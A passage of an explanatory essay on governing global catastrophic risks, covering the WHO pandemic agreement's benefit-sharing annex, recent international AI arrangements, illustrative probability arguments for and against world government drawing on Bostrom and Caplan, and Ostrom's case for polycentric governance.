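Promises to share vaccines are hard to keep once an outbreak begins. When a vaccine maker has the pathogen's genetic sequence, its government may want to keep all the doses. The health security official in Nathan and Hyams's study said that British and American politicians would have to put their own citizens first. The agreement therefore relies on binding contracts with manufacturers. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the agreement, reports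 that participating companies would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of their production in a pandemic emergency, and would donate at least half of that share. If they made a billion doses, WHO would receive 200 million, enough to give 100 million people two doses each.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that after the eighth round in September, they still disagreed about which pathogens the annex should cover and what laboratories and sequence databases would have to do. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake. The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 with progress but no final text. Three more rounds will follow in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des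 "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the World Health Assembly of May 2027 as the new target.

The agreement is more likely to achieve too little than to give WHO too much power. The United States, which says it left WHO in January 2026, is home to several large vaccine companies, and negotiators have yet to define which manufacturers count as participants. The agreement would not create a world health government. As Rebel News acknowledges, it gives WHO no power to impose lockdowns or vaccination.

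### Three arrangements for AI

International arrangements for advanced AI are newer and looser. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence about AI's risks and benefits. The panel can give governments a shared account of the facts but cannot set rules.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Later that month, President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)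 describes the accord as self-policing.

The panel addresses poor knowledge, and the channel might stop an incident from escalating into a conflict. The accord asks companies to take more care, but preventing a dangerous AI accident could depend on the weakest link. If so, the accord would not reduce the danger from companies and countries outside it. It also has no penalty for a signatory that breaks its promise.

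### The same mistake everywhere

A stronger global authority could fill some of these gaps, but its mistakes would affect every country at once. Suppose 100 countries each regulate a new technology, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of making a serious mistake. A world authority with better experts has only a 5 percent chance, but its decision applies to all 100 countries.

| | 100 separate countries | One world authority |
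|---|---|---|
| Average share of countries with the mistake | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that every country has it | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 5% |
| Chance that at least one country has it | 99.997% | 5% |

When countries decide separately, a worldwide disaster is almost ruled out if a mistake harms only the country that makes it, but almost certain if one mistake anywhere can harm everyone. The world authority is much safer in the second case, so the argument for central control is strongest for these weakest-link hazards. In practice, countries copy each other's rules, so their mistakes are not independent and separate decisions protect them less than they do in the table.

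### Bostrom's vulnerable world and Caplan's warning

The most radical argument for central power comes from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019). He suggests that some possible technology would make the destruction of civilisation almost certain unless governments first became far better at preventing it. One of his examples is a world where people can easily make nuclear weapons from common materials.

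If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would want to. Police who stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight. Nathan and Hyams report that Bostrom concludes that unknown technological threats are a strong reason for a world government and unprecedented surveillance of individuals, and that milder measures would probably be insufficient. Bostrom offers this as one consideration among others, since such powers would also be dangerous.

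The economist Bryan Caplan described that danger in a 2008 chapter, *The Totalitarian Threat*. He argued that totalitarian states have tended to relax their control after a leader's death, and that freer countries nearby showed people in those states a better way to live. A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbours, and new technology could help it find opponents and choose loyal successors. It might last indefinitely, which would make it an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

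Suppose the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending attack is 0.2 percent, and a world government would halve it but add a 0.1 percent yearly risk of permanent tyranny.

Without a world government: 0.2 percent a year

With a world government: 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 percent a year

The total is unchanged, so a world government would be worthwhile only if permanent tyranny were less bad than the attack, or less likely than assumed. Nobody can estimate these risks well, because neither a world government nor Bostrom's imagined technology has ever existed. This poor knowledge is a reason to distrust world government as a remedy, even though it is also a reason to take a global harm seriously.

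Defenders of global governance can reply that most proposals are far more modest. Giving inspectors to the three-person unit for biological weapons would not create a tyranny, and the much larger chemical weapons inspectorate has no army and cannot arrest anyone. This is a good answer to Caplan's worry as it applies to existing treaties, but it does not work for Bostrom's proposal, because a few inspectors could not find 8,000 people with household materials. The choice between mass surveillance and disaster arises only if destructive technology becomes that easy to use, and nobody has shown that it will.

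### Ostrom's many centres

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom favoured polycentric governance, in which many partly independent authorities at different levels work on the same problem. She applied the idea to climate change in 2009. Cities and countries can cut emissions without waiting for a global treaty. They often get cleaner air or lower energy bills right away, and they can copy what works elsewhere. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report on global catastrophic risks also emphasises coordinated action at every level, from individuals and communities to global institutions.

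Covid-19 shows the value of letting countries decide separately. In December 2020, Britain allowed up to 12 weeks between vaccine doses so that more people could have a first dose quickly. Other countries could watch the results, and some also lengthened the interval. A binding worldwide rule on dose intervals would have prevented this experiment. Separate borders also helped New Zealand keep the virus almost entirely out for long periods while it spread elsewhere.

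Ostrom recognised that free-riding and leakage, where a polluting factory moves to a place with weaker rules, remain problems in such a system. Experiments are also useful only if a failure stays local. A country that tries out lax standards for dangerous viruses, or sprays particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, exposes everyone to the result.

Countries can keep many of the benefits of separate decisions by agreeing on minimum standards instead of identical rules. If a minimum standard for virus laboratories proves too weak, any country can adopt a stricter one and show the others that it works. A worldwide ban is harder to correct. If governments wrongly banned a useful way of making vaccines, no country could legally use it to show that the ban was a mistake.
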